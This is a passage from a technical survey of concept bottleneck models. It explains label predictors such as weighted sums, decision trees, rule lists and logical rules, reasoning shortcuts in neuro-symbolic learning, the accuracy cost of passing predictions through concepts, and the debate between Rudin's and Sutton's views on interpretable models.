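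A more direct test would use texts where the concept and the label disagree, such as positive reviews that complain about the service. People would annotate these texts, and the developer would count the language model's errors separately for each label. If the model misses complaints much more often in positive reviews than in negative ones, the label is probably influencing its answers.

Vague questions cause other errors. Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 yes-or-no classification datasets. Accuracy was fairly high on average, but it was little better than chance on the question "Is the input about math research?" The texts labeled "no" came from fields such as chemistry and were full of numbers and formulas, so the models answered "yes" to most of them. A definition that covered the use of mathematics in other sciences might have helped.

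There is limited evidence on how much the wording of a question matters. In the brain study, two prompts and two language models gave similar predictions, and averaging their answers helped slightly. This suggests the choice of prompt mattered little overall, though many individual answers could still have changed. A developer can check this by asking the same question in several ways and counting how often the answer differs.

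These measurements used models from 2023 and 2024. Current models probably make fewer reading mistakes, but a better model is also better at guessing the label, so its annotations won't necessarily be less influenced by that guess. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues hid the task from the language model and told it only to find concepts that predict "Y". This keeps the model's assumptions about the task from shaping which questions it chooses. Hiding the task does less to keep those assumptions out of its answers, because a model that reads a whole review can usually tell whether the customer was happy.

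## Learning the relations between concepts and the answer

The label predictor f turns the detectors' description of an input into an answer. The form of f determines what kind of explanation a reader gets. A weighted sum shows how much each concept contributed, a decision tree gives a series of questions and answers, and a logical rule lists the conditions that the input met. Weighted sums are by far the most common choice. Of the roughly 100 methods that Knab and colleagues list, only six use symbolic reasoning such as logical rules. Developers who need more flexibility usually use a small neural network, which may be more accurate but is harder to interpret.

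### Weighted sums, points and curves

Consider an invented phishing classifier with four yes-or-no concepts: time pressure, a request to open an attachment, a request to reply, and an operational tone, meaning the routine wording of everyday business. It adds up a score and converts it to a probability:

score = −1.0 + 1.5 (time pressure) + 1.0 (attachment request) + 0.5 (reply request) − 2.0 (operational tone)

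P(phishing) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

In general, the score is b + Σ wⱼcⱼ, where b, the intercept, is the score of an email with none of the concepts. An email with time pressure and an attachment request scores −1.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. Without the time pressure, it scores 0, and the probability is 0.50.

A reader can see exactly how much each concept added to the score, but a concept's effect on the probability also depends on the other concepts. If the same email has an operational tone, its probability is 0.38, and removing the time pressure lowers it to 0.12, a drop of 26 points instead of 32, even though the weight hasn't changed. Time pressure always multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

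Weights are easy to overinterpret. If emails that ask people to open an attachment nearly always add time pressure, training can move weight from one concept to the other with hardly any change in accuracy. A small weight therefore doesn't show that a concept is unrelated to phishing. A classifier with many classes can also have a lot of weights, because each class needs a separate set. The CUB bird data, with 112 attributes and 200 species, requires 22,400.

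Someone who wants to use the classifier without a computer can restrict the weights to whole numbers, or points. The rule is then to answer "phishing" if

Σ sⱼcⱼ ≥ τ,

where the sⱼ are the points and τ is a threshold. Doubling the phishing weights gives 3, 2, 1 and −4 points with a threshold of 2. The first email gets 5 points, and without time pressure it gets 2, exactly on the threshold. These points lead to the same answers as the original weights at a cutoff of 0.50, because they are the same weights on a different scale. Most learned weights don't scale so neatly, and rounding them can change some answers, so some methods search for good whole numbers during training.

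A single weight also assumes that every step up in a concept's value has the same effect. That is harmless for yes-or-no concepts, which have only one step, but it may be wrong for counts and severity grades. Going from no suspicious links to one probably matters more than going from ten to eleven. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

score = b + Σ hⱼ(cⱼ).

Training fits the shape of each hⱼ, which a reader can plot to see what a particular value contributed. A well-known model of pneumonia risk has this form, with extra terms for some pairs of features.

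### Concepts that matter only in combination

Suppose the phishing classifier has two other concepts, "signed by a colleague" and "sent from a company address". An email with both is probably genuine, and one with neither is probably an ordinary message from outside. An email with only one is suspicious, because a colleague's name on an outside address suggests an impostor, and a stranger's name on a company address suggests a hijacked account.

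No weighted sum can express this. Call the weights w₁ and w₂, and suppose a positive score means phishing. The four kinds of email require

- neither concept: b < 0
- colleague's signature only: b + w₁ > 0
- company address only: b + w₂ > 0
- both concepts: b + w₁ + w₂ < 0

Adding the second and third lines gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 0. Adding the first and last gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ < 0, so no choice of weights works. Curves don't help either, since a curve for a yes-or-no concept has only two points.

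A decision tree handles the case easily. It first asks whether a colleague signed the email. If so, it asks about the address and answers "phishing" when the address is from outside. If not, it asks the same question and answers "phishing" when the address belongs to the company. In general,

f(c) = Σ vₗ · 1[c passes every test on the path to endpoint l],

where vₗ is the answer at endpoint l and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Only one term is nonzero for any email, so the explanation is the path that led to it.

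A rule list expresses the same thing as a sequence of "if" statements, and the first one that applies gives the answer:

1. If a colleague signed the email and it came from outside, answer "phishing".
2. Otherwise, if a stranger signed it and it came from a company address, answer "phishing".
3. Otherwise, answer "genuine".

Formally, f(c) = vᵢ for the smallest i whose condition rᵢ(c) is true, with a default answer if none is. A short list is easy to read, but each rule applies only when the conditions above it are all false, so a reader can't interpret the tenth rule of a long list on its own.

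Trees have two drawbacks here. The usual method for growing one picks the single question that best separates the classes, then repeats this within each branch. If all four kinds of email are equally common, neither concept predicts phishing by itself, so the method has no basis for choosing which to use first. Trees also represent some rules much less compactly than weighted sums do. A weighted sum can express the rule "at least five of these ten findings are present" with ten equal weights and a threshold, but a tree for it has 462 endpoints.

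A developer can also change the concept set instead of f. With a concept called "signature and address disagree", a weighted sum needs only one weight to get all four cases right. Whether a simple label predictor is good enough therefore depends partly on how many of the relevant combinations are already concepts.

### Trees of weighted sums and overlapping concepts

Some recent label predictors put small weighted sums inside a larger structure. *Concept Flow Models* puts them at the branching points of a tree whose endpoints are the classes. It builds the tree by averaging the CLIP embeddings of each class's images and repeatedly merging the most similar classes or groups. It then removes branching points that separate their groups poorly. A language model names the remaining groups and proposes concepts, and a regression that favours few nonzero weights picks the most useful concepts for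 each branching point.

At branching point v, the probability of taking branch j is

p(v → j) = exp(sⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/T),

where sⱼ is a weighted sum of the concept scores at that point and T is a learned number that controls how decisive the choice is. The score for a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, times a learned correction for that class. If a picture has a 0.9 probability of taking the "animal" branch and then a 0.8 probability of taking "cat", the product is 0.72.

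The method reportedly matches the accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck model that has the same concept budget. An early mistake is hard to undo, though. If the first branching point gives "animal" a probability of only 0.1, strong evidence for whiskers further down can't raise the product above 0.1. The groups also reflect what looks similar to CLIP, which may not match the categories an expert would use, and the paper recommends that people check the tree in specialised fields. (Other researchers have used decision trees to measure leakage.)

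Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, address a different problem, which is that CLIP's scores for related concepts rise and fall together. In their pictures of cats, dogs and cars, "tail" scores high even when a photograph shows only a cat's face. They don't try to separate such concepts. Instead, they group them with a Choquet integral, a formula from decision theory that can reward pairs of inputs as well as single ones. For concept scores u between 0 and 1, it is

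C(u) = Σ aⱼuⱼ + Σ [bⱼₗ min(uⱼ, uₗ) + dⱼₗ max(uⱼ, uₗ)],

where the second sum runs over pairs of concepts, and all the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The minimum is high only if both concepts are, so it works like a soft "and". The maximum works like a soft "or".

Suppose "hair" scores 0.8 and "muzzle" 0.4, and the weights are 0.2 for hair alone, 0 for muzzle alone, 0.5 for the minimum of the two scores and 0.3 for the maximum. The weighted sum is 0.16 + 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.60. A concept's importance is the weight it has alone plus half of each minimum and maximum weight that involves it, which gives 0.6 for hair and 0.4 for muzzle.

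The full model has two layers of these integrals. The first condenses the concepts into eight groups, and the second computes the class scores from the groups. Since no weight can be negative, a concept can count against one class only by raising the score of another. Across four datasets, the model ranked first or second in accuracy among the methods that Kazmierczak and colleagues compared. However, its accuracy on CUB was only 34.2 percent, because eight numbers are too few to distinguish 200 species well.

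The developer can remove an unwanted concept by setting all its weights to zero and rescaling the rest. But grouping concepts makes the explanation less specific. For example, a reader learns that a group containing hair, muzzle and tail favoured "cat", but can't tell whether the tail was visible.

### Logical rules

Sometimes people already know how the concepts determine the answer, and there is no need to learn f. Traffic law requires a driver to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, which in logical notation is

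stop ⇔ pedestrian ∨ red light.

Systems that combine neural detectors with rules like this are called neuro-symbolic. The detectors output probabilities, so the system has to apply the rule to uncertain concepts. A common method adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to each answer:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) P(c | x).

In an example from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a detector assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability is 0.72 for a red light alone, 0.02 for a pedestrian alone and 0.18 for both. The car should stop in all three cases, so the probability that it should stop is their sum, 0.92.

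The number of combinations doubles with each added concept, so 21 concepts have about two million. DeepProbLog, a programming language for such systems, rewrites the sum in a more compact form. Another option is fuzzy logic, which treats the concept values as degrees of truth and computes "a or b" as, for example, a + b − ab. This is often faster, but formulas that mean the same thing can get different values. If "red light" has the value 0.9, "red light or red light" gets 0.99.

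A developer can also use the rule only during training, by penalizing outputs that break it. The trained network then predicts the answer directly, which saves computation, but it may break the rule on new inputs.

Fixed rules give readers a precise explanation, such as "the car stopped because there was a red light". They also seem to require less concept annotation, because training on photographs labelled only "stop" or "go" can adjust the concept detectors until the rule produces the right answers.

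### Relations between objects

A single list of concepts for a whole picture leaves out how its objects relate. The list is "red, blue, cube, ball" whether a red cube is to the left or the right of a blue ball. To tell the two pictures apart, a model needs concept values for each object and for each ordered pair of objects, such as left_of(A, B), and a picture with ten objects has 90 such pairs.

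Inductive logic programming learns rules about relations from examples. The learner receives a set of background facts B, along with positive and negative examples, and looks for a set of rules H such that

B ∧ H ⊨ e for every positive example e, and B ∧ H ⊭ e for every negative one.

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies". Suppose the positive examples are pictures with a red object to the left of a cube. One way to search is to start with a rule that accepts every picture and add conditions until it rejects all the negative examples and still accepts the positive ones. The learner might first require a red object, then a cube, and finally the relation between them:

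positive(P) ← in(A, P), in(B, P), red(A), cube(B), left_of(A, B).

A and B can stand for any objects, so the same rule works for two objects or twenty. A decision tree over a fixed list of concepts would need a separate concept for every combination. But classical inductive logic programming expects facts that are either true or false, so a few detector mistakes can lead the search to a bad rule.

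Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built a system that answers questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. One neural network detects the objects in the picture and lists each one's shape, size, colour, material and position in a table. A second network translates the question into a short program of logical steps, which an ordinary program executor runs on the table. For "How many cubes are left of the red ball?", the program selects the red ball, finds the objects to its left, keeps the cubes and counts them.

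The system answered 99.8 percent of the test questions correctly. Each question produces its own f, and a reader can check the result of every step. If the count is wrong, the trace shows whether the table is missing a cube or the program selected objects from the wrong side. But the scenes contain a small, known set of shapes and colours, and real photographs are rarely this easy to describe in a table.

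Concept bottleneck models that handle related concepts more often use a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between concepts. The network can learn relations that nobody has written down, but it doesn't produce rules that a person can read.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Under the traffic rule, a detector that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light and vice versa still makes the car stop at the right times. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues calls this a reasoning shortcut, in which the model gives accurate answers that comply with the rule even though its concepts don't match their names. More photographs of the same kind won't help, because the right and wrong detectors lead to the same answer on every one.

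The shortcut does harm only when someone relies on the concepts or changes the rule. The car's explanation for stopping would mention a red light when the camera showed a pedestrian. An ambulance that used the same detector, with an added rule letting it pass red lights in an emergency, could drive on when people were in the road. Even a formal proof that the car always stops for "pedestrian" would be about the detector's label rather than actual pedestrians.

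A reasoning shortcut differs from leakage in that the swapped "pedestrian" value needn't carry any extra information. It can be a perfect yes-or-no detector of red lights that is mislabeled "pedestrian".

Shortcuts become possible when the rule gives the same answer for more than one combination of concepts, training uses only the answers, and the detector is flexible enough to learn the wrong assignment. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, show how to count the possibilities. Let c be the true concepts in an input, and let α(c) be the concepts the detector reports. The number of assignments that fit the training data perfectly is

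Σ_α 1[f(α(c)) = f(c) for every combination c in the training data].

For the traffic rule, a scene can contain a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither. Only "neither" means go, so the detector must report it correctly. The other three combinations all mean stop, so the detector can report any of them in place of another. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, of which 26 are shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules, which allow concepts to be swapped without changing any answer.

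A second task can rule out many of these assignments. Suppose the training data also include emergencies of every kind, in which the vehicle should stop only for pedestrians. Only four of the 27 assignments fit both tasks, and all four detect pedestrians correctly. Three of them are still shortcuts, but they are wrong only about whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present.

Marconato and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 by training a model to predict the sum, the product or both for pairs of handwritten digits, using the known rules of arithmetic. The training set contained only a few pairs, which made shortcuts easy to find. With DeepProbLog, the F1 score for identifying the digits was 0.00 when the model was trained only on sums, 0.38 when it was trained only on products, and 0.998 when it was trained on both.

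Restricting the detector can also help. If the "pedestrian" value could depend only on whether there was a pedestrian, and the "red light" value only on whether there was a red light, only the correct assignment would remain of the 27. This is easy for digits because the same network can read each digit separately. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on sums of two digits until each of three methods had produced 30 models with nearly perfect predictions. Without the restriction, 83 to 100 percent of these models had learned a shortcut, even though the training data contained every possible pair, while none had with the restriction. A street scene is harder to divide up because the developer would first have to find the pedestrians and the lights.

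When the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, DeepProbLog's F1 score was 0.85 for the sums but 0.001 for the digits, even with the digits separated. Adding a penalty for failing to reconstruct the image, a penalty for using some digits too rarely, or labels for some of the digits left the digit score near zero when each was used on its own. Combining all three raised it to 0.96.

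The same study found shortcuts in real dashcam scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Trained only on the actions, DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 0.71 for the actions and 0.39 for the concepts. With concept labels, the concept score rose to 0.61 and the action score fell slightly, to 0.68.

### When the model learns the rule as well

Most concept bottleneck models learn f from data, which leaves more room for error, because a mistake in f can cancel out a mistake in the concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, studied a task where the model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. For a small range of digits, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it.

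Whether a model learns the intended concepts without concept labels depends heavily on what it has to predict. One such bottleneck model learned to recognise digits almost perfectly when it had to predict their sum, with an F1 score of 0.99. When it only had to predict whether the sum was odd, the digit score fell to 0.09. The sum gives a lot of information about the digits. For instance, two copies of the same digit add up to twice its value. Whether the sum is odd depends only on whether each digit is odd or even, so the model can predict it without distinguishing a 3 from a 7. Even with the correct rule built in, the digit score was only 0.43.

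Bortolotti and colleagues then left out all pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one. A model can fit the remaining pairs by coding even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracting the second from the first. The result is 0 when both digits are even or both are odd, and 1 when an odd digit comes before an even one. For the missing pairs it is −1, which the model has never seen. The table shows F1 scores for the final answer with different kinds of training labels. "Rule examples" train f directly on true digits paired with the correct answer.

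| Labels in addition to the answers | Kinds of pairs seen in training | Pairs left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule examples | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Digit labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The model needed both digit labels and rule examples to do well on the missing pairs, because the labels only give the concepts their intended meanings and the examples only force f to learn the intended rule.

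If the count of shortcuts is zero, then under the researchers' assumptions any model that fits the data perfectly is guaranteed to have the intended concepts and rule, except that the concepts may appear in a different order or under different codes. One assumption is that the input always reveals the true concepts, which is false if a van hides the pedestrian. Calculating the count also requires knowing the correct rule and which combinations of concepts occur in the data.

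It may not be necessary to label the concepts in every example. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares new inputs with labelled examples of each concept. With one labelled example per concept, the F1 score for the concepts rose from 0.04 to 0.96 on a digit task similar to the one with 16 pairs, and from 0.25 to 0.94 on a task called Kand-Logic. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses one example per concept, to choose between assignments that fit the answers equally well. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, instead change how the network connects to the rules. They tie each network output to exactly one logical statement, which led to fewer shortcuts on digit tasks than methods that use soft probabilities.

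These results come largely from simple, controlled images. The theory behind the one-example method assumes that inputs with the same concept lie close together in the network's internal space. This is plausible for handwritten 7s but less so for pedestrians, who may be nearby, far away or half hidden behind a car. For a driving system, a developer should also label the concepts in a separate set of test scenes, including some with pedestrians but no red light and some with a red light but no pedestrians. A detector that swaps the two concepts would still get every stop decision right in those scenes, so the developer needs the concept labels to find the error.

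## The accuracy cost of passing through concepts

Even with accurate concept detectors and the correct rule, a model can make more mistakes than an end-to-end model because its concepts may leave out information relevant to the answer. If two emails have the same concept values but only one is phishing, the label predictor has to give both the same answer, even when their wording makes the difference obvious.

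Information theory gives this loss a size. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the number of bits by which knowing the input X reduces uncertainty about the answer Y. Since the detector computes the concept values C from the input alone,

I(Y;X) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X|C).

The last term, I(Y;X|C), is the information the input still provides about the answer once the concept values are known. It can't be negative, so the concept values never hold more information about the answer than the input does. They hold the same amount only if this term is zero, in which case the concept set is complete.

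An invented phishing classifier uses a single concept, whether the email asks the reader to open an attachment. Half of all emails contain no such request, and these are all genuine. Another 30 percent contain the request and are phishing, and the remaining 20 percent contain it and are genuine. If the full text is always enough to tell phishing from genuine emails, an end-to-end model could classify every email correctly. A model that uses only the concept can be right for at most 50 + 30 = 80 percent of emails, by answering "phishing" whenever there is a request and "genuine" otherwise. Always answering "genuine" would be right for 70 percent.

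The missing information is all in the emails with a request. Of these, 60 percent are phishing, so the uncertainty about each one is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits. They make up half of all emails, so I(Y;X|C) is about 0.49 bits. The uncertainty about the answer before seeing anything about an email is 0.88 bits, so the concept provides a little under half of the information needed for perfect classification.

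Neither a larger label predictor nor more training emails would recover the missing 20 points, because the predictor would still receive the same yes or no. The developer has to add a concept, such as "the recipient was expecting this attachment". If this concept separates the two kinds of request perfectly, I(Y;X|C) falls to zero and the best accuracy rises to 100 percent.

Losing information doesn't always reduce accuracy. Suppose instead that the full text could only divide the emails with a request into two equal groups, one with a 65 percent chance of phishing and the other with 55 percent. The best answer would be "phishing" for both groups, so the concept alone would be just as accurate, though the text would give more exact probabilities.

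Real concept models also lose accuracy when the detectors make mistakes or when the label predictor is too simple for the way the concepts combine. But the equation describes the best possible classifiers, and a network trained on limited data is less accurate than those. Training on concept annotations can raise accuracy by more than the bottleneck lowers it, so a concept model sometimes beats an end-to-end one.

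*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept sets are usually incomplete, because annotating every training example with many concepts is expensive and developers can't easily tell in advance which concepts a task will need. A classifier without the concept "scales", for example, will have trouble recognising reptiles. In one experiment on the CUB bird dataset, a strict bottleneck with 22 concepts classified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed values reached 73.3 percent. Both models detected the concepts about equally well, with an average AUC of 0.94, so most of the difference in accuracy probably comes from information the 22 concepts leave out.

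### The early comparisons

The best-known case of learned features outperforming hand-designed ones is the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which systems sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. A neural network that learned its own features from the pixels left the right class out of its top five guesses about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the best entry that used hand-designed features.

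The losing features summarised patterns of edges and colours around many points in the picture. They were not concepts in the sense used here, because nobody could have checked one against a photograph as one can check for a striped chest. The contest therefore showed that learned features beat engineered ones, but not how well a network would do if it learned to detect named concepts and had to answer from those.

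Koh and colleagues tested this in 2020, using the same kind of image network for both the bottleneck and end-to-end models. The table gives the models' task errors. Knee errors are in grades, on the scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Knee grade (root mean square error) | Bird species (percent wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
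| End-to-end, with an equally narrow layer | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| End-to-end, without the narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3 |
| Concepts and answer predicted side by side | 0.425 | 16.2 |

Adding a narrow layer barely reduced accuracy by itself, as the two end-to-end rows show. On the birds, tying the units in that layer to named attributes added between 2.4 and 6.8 points of error. Joint training added the least error because it can adjust the concept values to suit the task.

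On the knees, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the end-to-end network, although the independent model's small advantage was within the variation between training runs. The network in the last row also graded knees better than the end-to-end networks. It learned from the same concept annotations, but its answers did not depend on its concept values, so much of the bottleneck models' advantage probably came from the extra annotations. On the birds, the bottleneck models were 3.7 to 8.1 points less accurate than this network, a larger gap than with the end-to-end network.

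It isn't surprising that accuracy didn't drop on the knee task, since radiologists use the same findings to decide the grade. The bird results are harder to interpret. Park and colleagues got 99.8 percent accuracy from correct attributes, but those attributes describe the species rather than what a given photograph shows, so the high accuracy may not mean that the concept set is complete.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* repeats the test with the attributes that a worker recorded for each photograph. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on these annotations alone, and the best one named only 37.5 percent of the birds correctly. This is not a strict ceiling, because the labels contain mistakes and a yes-or-no label omits shades of colour that a network could use. Still, Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models were right about twice as often, at 76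 to 80 percent.

Much of that accuracy probably depends on information beyond what the attribute names describe, which is a form of leakage. The joint model loses 2.4 points, but a model that used only a bird's visible attributes could lose much more. Small differences between methods on CUB are therefore poor evidence of the size of that loss.

### The gap in recent image models

Recent concept models for large image collections usually start from a fixed, pretrained image network. Researchers then compare them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on that network's output. Tapli and colleagues made this comparison in 2026 using a ResNet-50, an older image network. On 100 ImageNet classes, the probe was right 91.3 percent of the time and the concept model 85.5 percent, so the concept model made two thirds more mistakes. On Places365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens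 and airports, the probe scored 47.3 percent and the concept model 35.4 percent.

These figures already include the effect of a technique for narrowing the gap. The researchers trained the label predictor to imitate the probe's outputs as well as to give the right answers, which raised accuracy by 3.2 points on the ImageNet classes and 1.8 points on Places365. A gap remained even though the label predictor could learn from the probe's answers, so the shortfall probably comes partly from the concept values the predictor receives.

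The gap also depends on how strictly the bottleneck limits the model. When Tapli and colleagues removed the ReLU from the concept detector, accuracy on the ImageNet classes rose nearly five points to 90.4 percent, close to the probe's, but the choice of concepts then hardly mattered.

Passing through concepts reduced accuracy less with stronger image networks. Tapli and colleagues tested four networks on the 100 classes, each with concept scores from four vision-language models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

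| Image network | Linear probe | Concept model, best scores | Concept model, worst scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 85.6 |
| DINOv2 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 89.3 |
| Franca | 94.1 | 93.7 | 88.4 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6 | 96.1 | 93.6 |

The three newer networks lost half a point of accuracy or less with the best vision-language model, and between 3.0 and 5.7 points with the worst. Picking the best of four results after seeing them slightly understates the loss. More importantly, the concept set for these 100 classes had 4,751 phrases, and with a list that long, a small loss is no evidence that the scores measure what the phrases describe.

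Models with far fewer concepts can also come close to the accuracy of end-to-end networks. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the model by Schrodi and colleagues, with about 21 active concepts per image, came within two points of the original network. AnyBottle, the method by Stammer and colleagues that selects learned features and then names them, ranged from 1.1 points above its end-to-end teacher on 102 kinds of flower to 2.2 points below it on skin lesions.

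The skin lesion result depended on adapting the features. Stammer and colleagues first used a dictionary of features learned from general web images, and the concept model was 12.4 points less accurate than the teacher. Training the dictionary further on skin lesions cut the gap to 2.2 points. The teacher used the same image network in both cases, so the network's output already contained the information, but the general dictionary had no good features for it. Further training didn't help with ten dog breeds, for which the general dictionary was already suitable.

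They also tested the method on text. With about 100 concepts each, the models were within 0.2 points of their teachers' accuracy on news topics and on sentences from medical abstracts. But the teacher was a small classifier on top of a fixed language network, so a model that matches it can still be several points less accurate than the best end-to-end model. The concept model for news scored 90.4 percent, whereas a fully fine-tuned network in Sun and colleagues' study scored 95.1 percent on the same collection.

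The loss of accuracy can disappear when the concept model is compared with a weak enough teacher. In another experiment on the medical sentences, the teacher was a small language model that had not been trained for the task. The concept model's accuracy was 15.9 points higher than this teacher's, but it was still only 43.8 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for the concept model that had learned from the better teacher.

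*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats the accuracy of an end-to-end network, 86.6 to 91.9 percent across its three datasets, as the upper limit for a concept model. The knee results show that a trained concept model can sometimes exceed that limit. The paper also adds training penalties meant to reduce leakage, and on CUB these made every kind of concept model it tested more accurate. So removing surplus information from the concept values doesn't always make the answers worse, at least when the original training was far from ideal.

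### Is there a trade-off at all?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that interpretable models need not be less accurate, though many researchers expect them to be. She is mainly writing about structured data, meaning tables whose columns already stand for something, such as a person's age or number of arrests. After careful preparation of such data, she writes, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between neural networks or large collections of decision trees and much simpler models, such as logistic regression or a short list of rules.

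One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, but a list of three rules based only on age and past crimes was equally accurate. Another is a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black-box model of loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and an additive model, which needed no separate explanation, won a prize.

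Rudin also objects to measuring the loss of accuracy on a fixed dataset. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid from repair tickets, manhole inspections and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. The team made much larger gains by examining what an interpretable model had learned, then correcting the data errors and false assumptions about how the records were produced that they found this way. A benchmark can't measure this benefit, because everyone has to use the same data.

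She offers a general reason why accurate simple models might exist. Let L(f) be a model's error rate and f* the best model found. The Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime, contains every model that is almost as good:

R = {f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε},

where ε is a small tolerance. Limited data can't single out one best model. For example, an accuracy of 80 percent measured on 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so many models will be hard to tell apart. Very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data, which suggests to Rudin that the set is often large and varied. A large, varied set is likely to include some models that a simple formula can approximate closely.

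This is a reason to look for a simple model rather than proof that one exists, and Rudin presents it that way. Finding the best short rule list or points system is also a difficult search problem.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws a much less encouraging conclusion from 70 years of AI research. Researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their systems, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a general method that can use much more computation eventually overtakes them. In Sutton's examples, deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and search with self-play had similar success in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, learned networks replaced methods based on edges and other hand-designed features.

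Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Human knowledge is valuable when computing power is fixed, but computing power grows enormously over a few years, and methods built around human knowledge tend to use the increase poorly. He recommends building in only the means of discovering structure and leaving out what people have already discovered. A fixed list of concepts is a clear example of what he would leave out.

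### Which data each argument fits

Rudin and Sutton are mostly writing about different steps. In Rudin's tables, the input already consists of meaningful quantities, so the concepts are the input, I(Y;X|C) is zero, and the only question is whether a simple f can use them well. Sutton's examples start from sound, pixels or game positions, where the hard part is finding useful quantities.

The Rashomon argument doesn't apply to this step. It supports the claim that many label predictors will do about equally well with the same concepts, but if those concepts leave out something important, all of the predictors will be missing it. They face the same kind of limit as in the phishing example, where no f could do better than 80 percent.

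Rudin's examples also involve outcomes that are hard to predict from any available data. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on events after their release, which no court record contains. When even the best model can't predict very well, there is less room for a simple one to do worse. The hospital data that Feng and colleagues used seem similar. The existing model of heart failure readmissions was not much better than guessing, and if the concepts from doctors' notes improved it, they did so by adding information missing from the table.

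A table can also hide the information lost when the data was summarized. If a column gives average pulse, a simple model may use it as well as any other model, but no model can recover the full recording from it.

Rudin accepts that neural networks have brought major gains in vision, but argues that they can still be interpretable. She points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. However, the parts are examples rather than named concepts, so a reader has to work out what the matching parts have in common.

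Sutton's essay contains no measurements, and its clearest examples of success are in games, where a program can generate as much training data as it needs by playing itself, while a hospital can't generate more patients. His argument is about which methods do best over decades, so it is little help to a developer choosing a classifier this year with a few hundred annotated x-rays. A concept bottleneck model also builds in less knowledge than the systems he criticises, because it learns to detect each concept.

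The recent results support parts of both arguments. In Tapli and colleagues' experiments, replacing ResNet-50 with Perception Encoder raised the best concept model's accuracy from 90.1 to 96.1 percent. That gain is five times the 1.2-point gap between the ResNet concept model and the ResNet probe, so the concept model on the newer network was also more accurate than the probe on the older one. This fits Sutton's view that the quality of the learned features matters most, but it also shows that concept models can benefit from better networks.

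AnyBottle's results support Rudin's claim about simple label predictors and extend it beyond tables. Given suitable features, a weighted sum of about 100 of them matched a small neural network on both text datasets. But an algorithm, rather than people, found these features inside a large pretrained network, and they were named last, which is closer to what Sutton recommends.

Classifiers built from concepts that people can put into words are less accurate on some kinds of raw data. The text model by Ludan and colleagues nearly matched a fine-tuned language model on sentiment but was almost 20 points behind on fake news. The fine-tuned model evidently used patterns in the news articles that the text model's questions didn't capture. Some of those patterns may have been quirks of the dataset, in which case the higher score wouldn't mean that the fine-tuned model was better at detecting false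 stories.

Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black-box model to also report the accuracy of an interpretable one, so that others can judge whether the difference justifies using the black box. Developers of a concept model can also look for the cause of a difference by measuring the accuracy of three models on the same test examples: an end-to-end model, the full concept model, and a label predictor trained and tested on correct concept values. If the label predictor scores low, this suggests that concepts are missing or that the predictor is too simple, and trying a more flexible predictor helps to show which. If it scores high but the full concept model scores low, this suggests that the errors come from the concept detectors. The label predictor test requires concept annotations made for each example rather than copied from its class.

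## Where concepts help: less data, shifted data and replaceable parts

Most benchmarks give a model thousands of training examples and then test it on more data of the same kind. A hospital may have far fewer examples, and its patients and scanners change over time. A concept model can then be the better choice, even if it is no more accurate than an end-to-end model on a benchmark.

### Learning from fewer examples

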